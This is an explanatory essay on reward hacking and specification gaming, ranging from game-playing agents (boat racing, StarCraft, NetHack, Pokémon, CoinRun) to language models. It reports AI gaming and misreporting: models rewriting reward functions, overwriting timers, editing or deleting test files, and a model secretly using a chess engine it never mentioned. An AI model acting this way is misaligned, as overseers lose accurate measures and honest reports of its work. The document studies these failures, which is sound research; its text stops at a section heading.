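In the clear cases of farming, something that gives reward reappears after the agent has taken it. Most of these cases date from 2016 to 2021, and the agents were far weaker than current ones, but the rewards were ordinary ones that a designer might still choose.

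OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the boat raced.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timing each lap to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

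The targets in the lagoon play the same role as the endless block in the coin level. Circling scored more than even a perfect ordinary race, so longer training would have given the agent no reason to go back to racing. DeepMind describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which designers add to make a task easier to learn, and says that here it changed which policy was best. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add that nobody could have found the fault by looking at the reward alone. The agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon.

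OpenAI's post doesn't report a repaired agent, but its writers, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, suggested remedies. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also judge some of the agent's runs, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Another idea was to train the agent on many racing games so that it would learn that the goal of a race is to finish. They were warier of this idea because an agent that had learned from other games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty might assume the same in a setting where it matters much more.

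Agents have found loops in Atari games too, which were for years the standard test for such agents. In 2018 Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter described one in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and clears a level by changing the colour of each cube. Their agent, trained on the score with an evolutionary method, lured an enemy into following it off the edge. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it kept repeating the move. Atari researchers commonly cap the length of an episode, often at 30 minutes of play, which limits how many points a loop can earn, but the loop may still earn more than progressing through the game would.

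In StarCraft II, a strategy game about battles between armies, agents farmed the enemy's shields. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The intended goal is to win as many battles as possible. By default, agents receive reward for damage and kills, with a bonus for victory. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses these battles as a test, lists the rewards as 10 for a kill and 200 for a win.

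The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents would repeatedly spare Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recover, and damage them again. Agents get the reward for killing an enemy only once, but they can keep earning reward from a living enemy as long as its shield regrows. Even a large bonus for winning may not prevent this, because agents that expect to win later lose little by farming first, like the Mario agent that collects coins for 395 steps and touches the flag as time runs out.

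The designers patched the exploit. The benchmark also offers a simpler reward, +1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing it, so damaging a shield earns nothing in itself. The designers still encourage researchers to use the default reward so that results stay comparable.

Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red with a reward for unfamiliar screens. The agent lingered by animated water and flowers until Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new.

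### NetHack, where people did some of the farming

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. To win, or "ascend", a player has to go down through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve an amulet and carry it back up. Ascension is so rare that an agent rewarded only for ascending would have almost nothing to learn from. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), software that lets learning programs play the game, therefore includes a task in which the reward is the increase in the game's score. Early on, the score depends mostly on killing monsters and descending levels.

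The 2021 NetHack Challenge competition drew 631 submissions. The organisers ranked them by number of ascensions and used the median score to break ties. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there repeatedly. The organisers, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), however, describe the behaviour as an intentional restriction in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, where they report that several entries rarely left the first level. The competition rotated the starting character and used median results, which gave teams a strong incentive to do better with the weaker characters, such as the Tourist. Staying near the surface kept those characters away from dangerous monsters, but it probably also caused many of them to starve, because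 food runs out for a player who doesn't explore.

The winning entry, AutoAscend, had no learned policy and followed rules its programmers wrote by hand. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), its general plan was to stay on the first dungeon level until the character reached experience level 8 and then descend rapidly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) plots 3,402 of its games, which fall into two groups. In one, the bot spent a very large number of turns on the first dungeon level and never went much further. In the other, it descended rapidly, sometimes as far as dungeon level 11. Gaining strength before a dangerous descent is also sensible play, so it would be unfair to call all of this farming.

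NetHack is therefore weaker evidence about learning agents than the boat race, although it does show a scoring rule leading human programmers to favor points over progress. Hambro and colleagues conclude that many teams raised their scores at the expense of getting deeper into the dungeon. Better play generally does earn a higher score. AutoAscend's median was 5,300, while a sample of winning human games averaged almost 7 million. But some expert players try to win with as low a score as possible, so a low score doesn't always mean poor play.

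Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests award credit for reaching particular achievements in the game instead. Researchers have since adopted a measure of progress, though mostly alongside the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (September 2026) still uses the change in NetHack score at each step as the reward, but includes a separate progress measure because a higher score doesn't always mean that the agent is closer to winning.

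## Where in the cycle of action, observation and reward does the opening lie?

The proxy reward can diverge from the intended goal at four points in the cycle: the rule that turns events into reward, the observation the rule uses, what the environment lets actions do, and the channel that computes and delivers the reward. A better scoring rule would have stopped the CoastRunners boat from going in circles, but a good rule doesn't prevent failures at the other three points.

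### The rule that turns events into reward

In the coin level, the only flaw is in the reward rule, which makes coins worth more than finishing. The code counts the coins correctly, and the agent receives the reward the rule specifies.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a StarCraft II experiment in which the agents control three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which win at close quarters. The agents soon won almost every time. Then their average return began to climb steeply while their win rate fell and became unstable, so anyone watching only the return would have thought this was the best phase of training. Apparently the agents had learned to collect reward by repeatedly damaging the Zealots' shields, which regenerate. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* had scaled the rewards so that a team could earn at most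 about 20 per battle, but that limit works only if each enemy can take a limited amount of damage.

A rule can also leave out something too obvious to mention, as happened with the robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists the missing conditions: the block's top face should be above its bottom face, and the bottom face should line up with the top of the other block.

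### The observation behind the reward

Reward code works on pictures, sensor readings or numbers in memory. These can be misleading, so a sensible rule may reward something that only looks right. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could close its eyes.

Suppose a designer can't read the Mario game's memory and instead uses an image-recognition program to check the screen for Mario at the flagpole. If the program mistakes a thin piece of scenery for the pole, Mario can stop there and collect the reward. Kimura and colleagues reported a real case of this kind, in which Mario earned reward for predictable pictures by standing still.

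The best-known example involves a simulated robot hand and a human judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of an agent and picks the one closer to the goal. A program finds the reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent trains on that function. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took the person less than an hour.

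When the task was to grasp a ball, the agent learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which made it seem on screen to be holding the ball. The agent didn't need any concept of a camera or a judge to learn this. If human judges prefer clips in which the hand covers the ball, the estimated reward for that position rises, and training makes the position more frequent. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth, without changing the question they were asked.

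The Pokémon agent that lingered by the flowers had a reward based on pixels. Whidden's program stored shrunken screenshots and compared each new screen with them. If none was close enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screenshot. In Whidden's account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, this worked well at first, and the agent quickly left its starting room. It then got stuck in a part of the first town where water and flowers moved and characters walked around.

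If three characters can each stand on any of ten squares and the water has four animation frames, an agent can see about 4,000 different pictures (10 × 10 × 10 × 4) from one spot. Walking to the next town takes longer and earns less reward for novelty.

After Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the agent explored the rest of the map. But with a higher threshold, a new place that resembles an old one may earn no reward. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap required a reward for novelty, random animation and an agent that works from raw pixels. An agent told only "there are flowers here" would have ignored the animation, but it might have found something else that kept changing in such descriptions. Removing the trap didn't make the agent good at the game. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports that after 50,000 hours of training it could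 defeat the first gym leader, one of the game's bosses, but couldn't get through the next big obstacle, Mt. Moon.

### What the environment lets actions do

Even if the rule rewards the right event and the code detects it accurately, the agent may cause that event in a way the designers assumed was impossible. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is the false assumption, and that a simulator bug is just one way an assumption can be false.

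In the version of the coin level with 20 coins in the block and a bonus of 10, the best policy is to empty the block and walk to the flag, for a return of 9.58. If a bug refills the block each time Mario takes the last coin, jumping forever gives a return of 10, so the agent never leaves, although nobody has changed the reward.

Simulated physics has given agents many openings of this sort. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, so the reward matched the real aim of the game. In early versions the floor went on forever, and the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the play area and added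 a penalty for leaving it.

After that, the teams learned to play as the researchers had hoped. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground. Seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, jump on top of the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Both tricks won within the game's rules, and were a problem only because the researchers wanted strategies that people might also use.

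Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early StarCraft experiments without the extra rewards for damage, so farming shields would have earned the agents nothing. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over their units, and it was fairly good at winning battles. The rewards went up, so the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

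The environment can also be a neural network that imitates a game, so the network's mistakes become part of the rules the agent plays by. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a scenario from the shooter game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The agent's reward was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 runs of random play, then trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed picture and whether the agent would die. They trained a small controller to play entirely inside this model, then tested it in the real game.

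A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. The scores are average steps survived.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent had a nearly perfect score in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn from. In the initial experiments, however, the agent found exploits, moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing and made half-formed fireballs disappear. The controller also received the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing all the memory of a game engine, and this made it easier to find movements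 that caused the model to make errors. Higher temperatures made the model more random and such tricks less reliable, and at 1.15 the agent did better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the agent learned less.

### The reward channel

Hardware has to compute and store the reward, and an agent might be able to interfere with it there. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information that goes into it. An agent has an incentive to do either if it can and if doing so would raise the reward it receives.

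Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R = \theta_D \times D + \theta_K \times K,$$

where $D$ and $K$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. The designers want $\theta_D = 1$ and $\theta_K = -1$, so that only diamonds are worth collecting. But these two values are also part of the grid, and the agent can switch each of them between −1 and 1 by standing on a particular tile. The best policy is to set both to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks, this gives 3 per step instead of 1.

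In another version, the agent tampers with the reward function's input. The function counts diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

Mario games offer a partly real example, because human players have run their own programs inside *Super Mario World*, a 1990 Super Nintendo game, using only the controllers. TASVideos (2014), a site for runs with every button press planned in advance, hosts one such run by a player called Masterjun. For about 100 seconds, he arranges where moving objects appear and disappear. He then uses a glitch to create an object that the game doesn't normally use. When the game looks up the code that controls this object, it jumps to the wrong place in memory,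 where the arranged objects redirect it to the controller inputs. From then on, the console runs button presses as program instructions. With eight simulated controllers, each read three times per frame, he can enter 48 bytes per frame.

In 2016 a player called SethBling did something similar by hand. He used glitches to write 331 bytes into the console's memory and turned the game into *Flappy Bird* (Hackett, 2016, *This ‘Super Mario World’ Hacker Wins*).

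The score is also a number in the console's memory, so an agent rewarded for increasing it could, in principle, use the same glitch to write a higher score without earning any points. Everitt and colleagues class this as tampering with the reward function. In a common set-up, though, the reward code runs outside the simulated console and only reads the score from it, so the agent would be changing the code's input rather than the code itself.

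Whether the trick is worthwhile depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. At ten button presses a second, a set-up of 100 seconds takes 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless coin block is worth 100 coins, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004 per cent of its value. The agent would do better to stay at the block unless rewriting the score gave it more than about 2.3 million coins' worth of reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, about 2,700 coins' worth would be enough.

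An agent that explores by pressing random buttons is extremely unlikely to find the trick. The set-up lasts about 6,000 frames. Even if only 100 of the button choices had to be exact, and the agent had only five buttons, a random sequence would get them right about once in $10^{70}$ attempts. The intermediate steps earn no extra reward, so the learning rule has no partial success to reinforce. Many agents also choose a new action only every few frames, which may be too coarse for the timing the glitch needs.

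The people who found the glitch knew how the game's code and the console's memory worked. A system that can read code could find glitches the same way instead of searching at random. People can see how such exploits would lead to reward, so Everitt and colleagues see no reason in principle why an advanced learning system couldn't discover them.

In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, the AI researcher Michael Cohen goes further and argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for such exploits. To do well in unfamiliar games, it has to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. "Reward comes from playing well" and "reward comes from whatever the score display shows" fit all its past experience equally well. The agent can tell which is right only by interfering with the display, and if it does, the result will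 support the second hypothesis. Cohen expects that a Mario agent of this kind, having learned to attend to the score at the bottom of the screen, would try to interfere with it. He doesn't expect this of a chess program, because the idea that it is on Earth, inside a computer that simulates a board, is much more complicated than the idea that winning brings reward, and chess moves are a poor way to test the more complicated idea.

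An interviewer raised an objection associated with the researcher Alex Turner, that training uses reward to select behaviour, so the resulting agent needn't want reward or know that it exists. Cohen replied that an agent facing a series of new games still has to treat some observation as evidence of what it should do, and that it could interfere with that observation. The objection seems right for the Mario agents described so far, whose tables and networks only link screens to buttons. Cohen's argument applies to agents that plan ahead using a model of how their reward comes about, and it depends on those agents having long time horizons and being able to experiment with little loss.

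### Can anyone judge a reward function without its environment?

Dharna and colleagues conclude from the boat race that designers have to consider "the environment in its entirety" as well as the reward function. The coin level supports this conclusion, since with the same reward code Mario reaches the flag when the block holds 20 coins but not when its coins never run out.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, no proxy is unhackable when every possible policy is open to the agent. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on what the agent can do, which is limited by things like the walls around the hide-and-seek area or the missing left button in Ponnock and Ho's Mario.

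Bonuses from potential-based shaping leave the best policy unchanged in any environment, so a designer can approve them without having seen the level. But that guarantee covers only the bonuses, and it doesn't help if the main reward is wrong, the camera is badly placed or the agent can rewrite the score.

Nobody can examine an entire environment, either. Dharna and colleagues retell an older case in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly but didn't oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. To foresee this, the researchers would have had to treat those computers as part of the environment.

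The claim also leaves out the agent's ability. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on a NetHack task that required it to descend several levels and find a character called the Oracle. It succeeded in an unprecedented 40 per cent of runs, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other creatures. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward code counted that as success. Earlier methods had not found this exploit in the same task. The researchers suspect that their method found it because it explored more effectively, guided by a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. Even thorough testing with the weaker agents would not have revealed the flaw in the reward.

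The Oracle case could belong under more than one of the four headings. The reward code relied on a misleading appearance, but the rule also made no exception for hallucination, and the game let the agent bring on the hallucination. A Minecraft agent exploited a similar combination. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The agent used this display bug to collect the reward for making a crafting table, and then had no real table on which to make a pickaxe. The game's developers could fix the bug, or the researchers could reward only real crafting.

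The robot hand is another borderline case. It moved in front of the ball and so changed what the camera could show, which is close to tampering with the reward function's input. The Pokémon agent, by contrast, only walked to a place where the picture kept changing. Dharna and colleagues classify the case of the StarCraft agents that left the field by how it was repaired. They call it a flaw in the environment because the designers changed the boundary. If the designers had instead subtracted reward whenever the built-in player took over, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

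## Which behaviours count as reward hacking, and which do not?

The same run through a Mario level can be reward hacking for one designer and a success for another, because the usual definitions depend on what the designer wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes reward hacking as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Krakovna and colleagues similarly define *specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the outcome its author intended. One of their examples is a student who copies someone else's homework, gets the right answers and learns nothing.

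Neither definition requires the agent to know that the wording and the intention differ. Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, now treat the two names as synonyms. Mathematical definitions, such as the one by Skalse and colleagues, replace the designer's intent with a true reward function.

The two verbal definitions differ mainly in borderline cases. *Concrete Problems* has a separate category, negative side effects, for damage to things the reward leaves out, such as a vase that a robot knocks over while moving a box. Krakovna and colleagues make no such exception, so if the designer wanted the box moved and the vase intact, the broken vase seems to fit their definition. They also use "specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward function.

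Both definitions include reward tampering. *Concrete Problems* presents reward hacking as a generalisation of *wireheading*, an older name for an agent taking control of its own reward signal. Krakovna and colleagues list tampering among the challenges of specification gaming.

In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that using one name for both has caused confusion. He writes that researchers have seen many systems find unintended solutions to a task, but that this doesn't show that those systems pursue the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The line between the two isn't always clear, though. One reader replied with an example of an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote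 the timer to show 0. Another reader considered the timer an input to the reward, like a camera, which would make this trick more like the robot hand blocking the view of the ball than like rewriting the reward function.

### When the reward is right and the agent still misses the goal

We can distinguish reward hacking from most similar behaviours by checking whether a run earned a high reward and whether it achieved the intended goal.

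| | Reward earned | Intended goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | Missed | A boat circles a lagoon for points instead of racing |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Low in new situations | Missed, by an agent that still plays skilfully | An agent runs past the coin it was trained to collect |
| Failure to learn | Low | Missed | Mario keeps walking into the first Goomba |
| Welcome surprise | High | Achieved | A Go program wins with a move no expert expected |

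The example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right without touching any obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character takes the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 steps.

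Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. The coin earned a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The result was the same across ten training runs with different random seeds.

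In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour either one. Going right was apparently easier to learn. To check what the agent was heading for, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

The agent's second component, a *critic*, estimated the return from each screen. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and they did not change significantly when a coin was visible. So the two components had learned different proxies for the coin.

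Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A baseline program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent of levels, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. In one of their levels, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

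On screen, CoinRun looks like the coin level in reverse, since the coin is the goal and the end of the level is the distraction. The more important difference is that the coin level's reward code gives Mario more reward for staying under the block than for finishing, while CoinRun's reward code is correct and gives nothing to an agent that runs past the coin. A designer can therefore tell the two failures apart by scoring the run with the training reward.

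Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation also need different repairs. In CoinRun, the reward rule already measured the goal, so a better rule wouldn't have helped, but more varied training levels did. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. In a separate replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

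Behaviour alone can be misleading about whether an agent is reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues built another game in which the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. It looked like the agent in the coin level, hoarding objects instead of finishing, but the keys had never earned it any reward.

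### Failures to learn and welcome surprises

An agent can also miss the goal because it hasn't learned to do anything well. Langosco and colleagues offer a test for this, which compares two explanations of a run $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The test compares two probabilities for the same run. The first is the probability of the run if it came from an agent heading for some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The second is its probability if it came from a device that reacts in a fixed way to what is in front of it, averaged over the possible devices. If the first is larger and the reward is low, the agent has pursued the wrong goal. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a run towards the goal's old position came from an agent. The figure was 0.0674 for a run that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route. The calculation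 quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

In the coin level with a flag bonus of 20, the half-trained agent stays under the block, as if it were farming coins, and heads for the flag only after more training. Its early behaviour is easy to mistake for reward hacking, but it doesn't meet the definition in *Concrete Problems*, which requires a solution that maximises the objective.

Surprising behaviour isn't necessarily reward hacking either. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a *shoulder hit* on the fifth line of the board at move 37. Players learn as children to make that move on the third or fourth line. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move has since become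 part of what players know about Go.

Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 and the robot arm that flipped its Lego block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and write that they have no objective way to tell the desirable solutions from the undesirable. These two examples, though, seem possible to tell apart by what the designers wanted. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and it did, but the robot's designers wanted one block on top of another and got a block lying upside down. The distinction is harder to draw when the designers haven't decided what they want.

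### Three hard cases in Mario

Suppose an agent earns reward for collecting coins and a bonus for reaching the flag, and three designers want different things from it. The first wants Mario to touch the flag by any route. The second wants an agent that can handle enemies and gaps, and treats reaching the flag as a sign that it can. The third wants the fastest possible finish. These cases are invented, but the first level of the original game has a pipe that leads through an underground room and comes out near the flag.

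| What the agent does | Any route to the flag | Skill with obstacles | Fastest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a hidden pipe past half the level | Success | Reward hacking | Success |
| Uses a glitch to slip through a wall and finish sooner | Success | Reward hacking | Success |
| Collects coins on the way to the flag | Success | Success | Reward hacking, if the detours cost time |

Nintendo put the pipe there on purpose, but using it can still be reward hacking for the second designer, who set up the training to get something else. Nintendo presumably never intended the glitch, yet two of the three designers have no complaint about it. A fourth designer, who trains agents to find bugs before a game goes on sale, would welcome it. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that when a research benchmark is meant to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent solved the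 task through a loophole, and that finding one is even a good sign.

A designer who never thought about the pipe won't have judged whether using it counts as reward hacking before the agent finds it. Some designers would then be annoyed, and others would realise that they only cared about reaching the flag.

Anyone counting cases of reward hacking must first decide which behaviours qualify, and that choice affects the count. The same problem arises in tests of language models that write programs, where automatic checks decide whether the work passes. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines hacking by the agent's acts, so an agent that alters the checks has hacked even if its program is correct. A definition based on outcomes would not count that run as hacking. A Mario designer must likewise decide whether an agent that reaches the flag through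 a forbidden glitch has hacked.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks for measuring reward hacking, produced two cases that are harder to label. In one, a model edits a faulty test file so that it accepts every correct answer, which a user might well welcome. In the other, a model deletes the test files after its program has passed. This is bad behaviour that most users would object to, but it is not reward hacking because the model gains nothing from the deletion.

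*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) handles the ambiguity by defining reward hacking separately for each environment. In one environment, about flattery, a broad definition covers any agreement with the user for reasons other than truth, while a narrow one covers only sorting users by how trusting they are and answering them differently. Under the narrow definition, the models trained by reinforcement learning rarely described the hack in their written reasoning, so the choice of definition can change how openly a model appears to cheat.

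### Did the chess player cheat?

Some critics go further and argue that the term is ill-defined, at least for systems that receive their task in words. To support this view in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an earlier test in November 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays one game against a strong chess program. The instructions say that the test measures "your ability to play chess" and that only a win scores. They don't forbid outside help, and Astra could run the chess engine Stockfish.

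Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one. It never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short file that defined it as what the model can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. With that definition, Astra did not use the engine in any of 5 runs and lost every game.

Five runs are few. A model that used the engine 40 per cent of the time would still avoid it in all five about 8 per cent of the time. But Hoang also tried 41 shorter wordings and ran the best five ten times each:

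| Change to the instructions | Runs with the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" becomes "your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Hoang concludes that the original result is weak evidence of cheating. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so Astra could reasonably have counted the available tools as part of its ability. He wants researchers to distinguish a model that fails to infer an unstated rule from one that knowingly breaks a rule. In an earlier study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine and found that some often hacked the test instead of playing normally. Critics made the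 same complaint there, saying that the instructions had not ruled this out.

In the best reply to Hoang, a comment under the post, Brendan Long compares such a model to a genie that grants wishes only as worded. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and keep the ones that worked, but someone with a real task needs to know beforehand that the model will do what they mean.

The reply works because it doesn't depend on what Astra understood. The testers wanted to measure how well Astra plays chess, and a score earned by Stockfish doesn't measure that, whether Astra misread the instructions or ignored them. Hoang's results can't show which it did, because a clearer instruction would help a model that had misunderstood but might also restrain one that had understood and needed a firmer rule. His objection therefore counts against calling the behaviour cheating more than against calling it reward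 hacking.

### Does there have to be a reward?

The chess test is also hard to classify because nobody was training Astra and it received no reward for winning. In *steve2152's Shortform*, Byrnes defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that whoever set up the reward didn't want. He is puzzled that people apply the term to lying and cheating by o3, an OpenAI model, after its training. By his definition, Astra's games weren't reward hacking, however it interpreted the instructions.

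*confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes two narrower terms. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* happens in training, when the reward favours behaviour the developers didn't want. *Task gaming* means cheating on a task that someone has described to the model. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a reward that slightly favours the word "genuinely" will produce a model that overuses it, which isn't cheating. A model might also learn persistence from correct rewards, then carry it too far and cheat on a task it can't solve honestly. That cheating would have the same structure as the CoinRun failure, and correcting the reward would not remove it.

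The essay recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the failure in training, which is closest to the older definitions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction and uses "deployment-time specification gaming" for what models do after training. Many researchers still use one term for both. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, does this too, although it notes that the models it tests get no reward for their scores.

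### Does "hacking" imply intent?

The word "hacking" usually implies breaking into a system on purpose, which is misleading for the game-playing agents. Dharna and colleagues write that the NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels to kill monsters "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". *Concrete Problems* imagines an agent that finds a bug in its reward code, and notes that for the agent, the bug is simply part of how the environment works. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses theories of crime as sources of hypotheses about when language models will cheat, but does not claim that machines are offenders.

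The question of intent at least makes sense for language models, since they can read a rule and describe what it forbids, but answering it is harder. Turner points out that different motives can produce the same behaviour, and that even written reasoning about "getting a higher reward" can have several explanations. Astra may not have mentioned the engine because it was concealing it, or because it saw nothing worth reporting. A useful check would be to show the model the same instructions in a separate conversation, ask whether they allow an engine, and compare its answer with what it does during the game.

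## How far can a stand-in for the real goal be trusted?

An unhackable proxy, as Skalse and colleagues define it, can be trusted completely. Their test uses the *expected return* $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$, which is its average return over many runs. A proxy is *hackable* if the agent has two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

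If there is no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*. A tie in either reward does no harm.

Three policies are enough to show how the test works on the coin level with no discounting and a 400-step clock that the agent can see.

| Policy | Coins | Proxy return, bonus 10 | Proxy return, bonus 500 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at once | 0 | 10 | 500 | 1 |
| Farm, then finish | 395 | 405 | 895 | 1 |
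| Farm to the end | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

With a bonus of 10 for reaching the flag, the proxy is hackable. An agent that farms coins until the episode ends earns 400 without ever reaching the flag, while one that walks straight there earns only 10. The best policy for the proxy still finishes the level, but an agent whose training stalls at the 400-point policy does not finish it.

To remove the bad pair, the designer must set the bonus to at least 400, so that walking at once earns at least as much as farming to the end. With a bonus of 500, the proxy is unhackable across these three policies, though it still differs from the true reward because it gives different scores to the two policies that finish, which the true reward treats as equal.

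### Why almost every proxy fails the test

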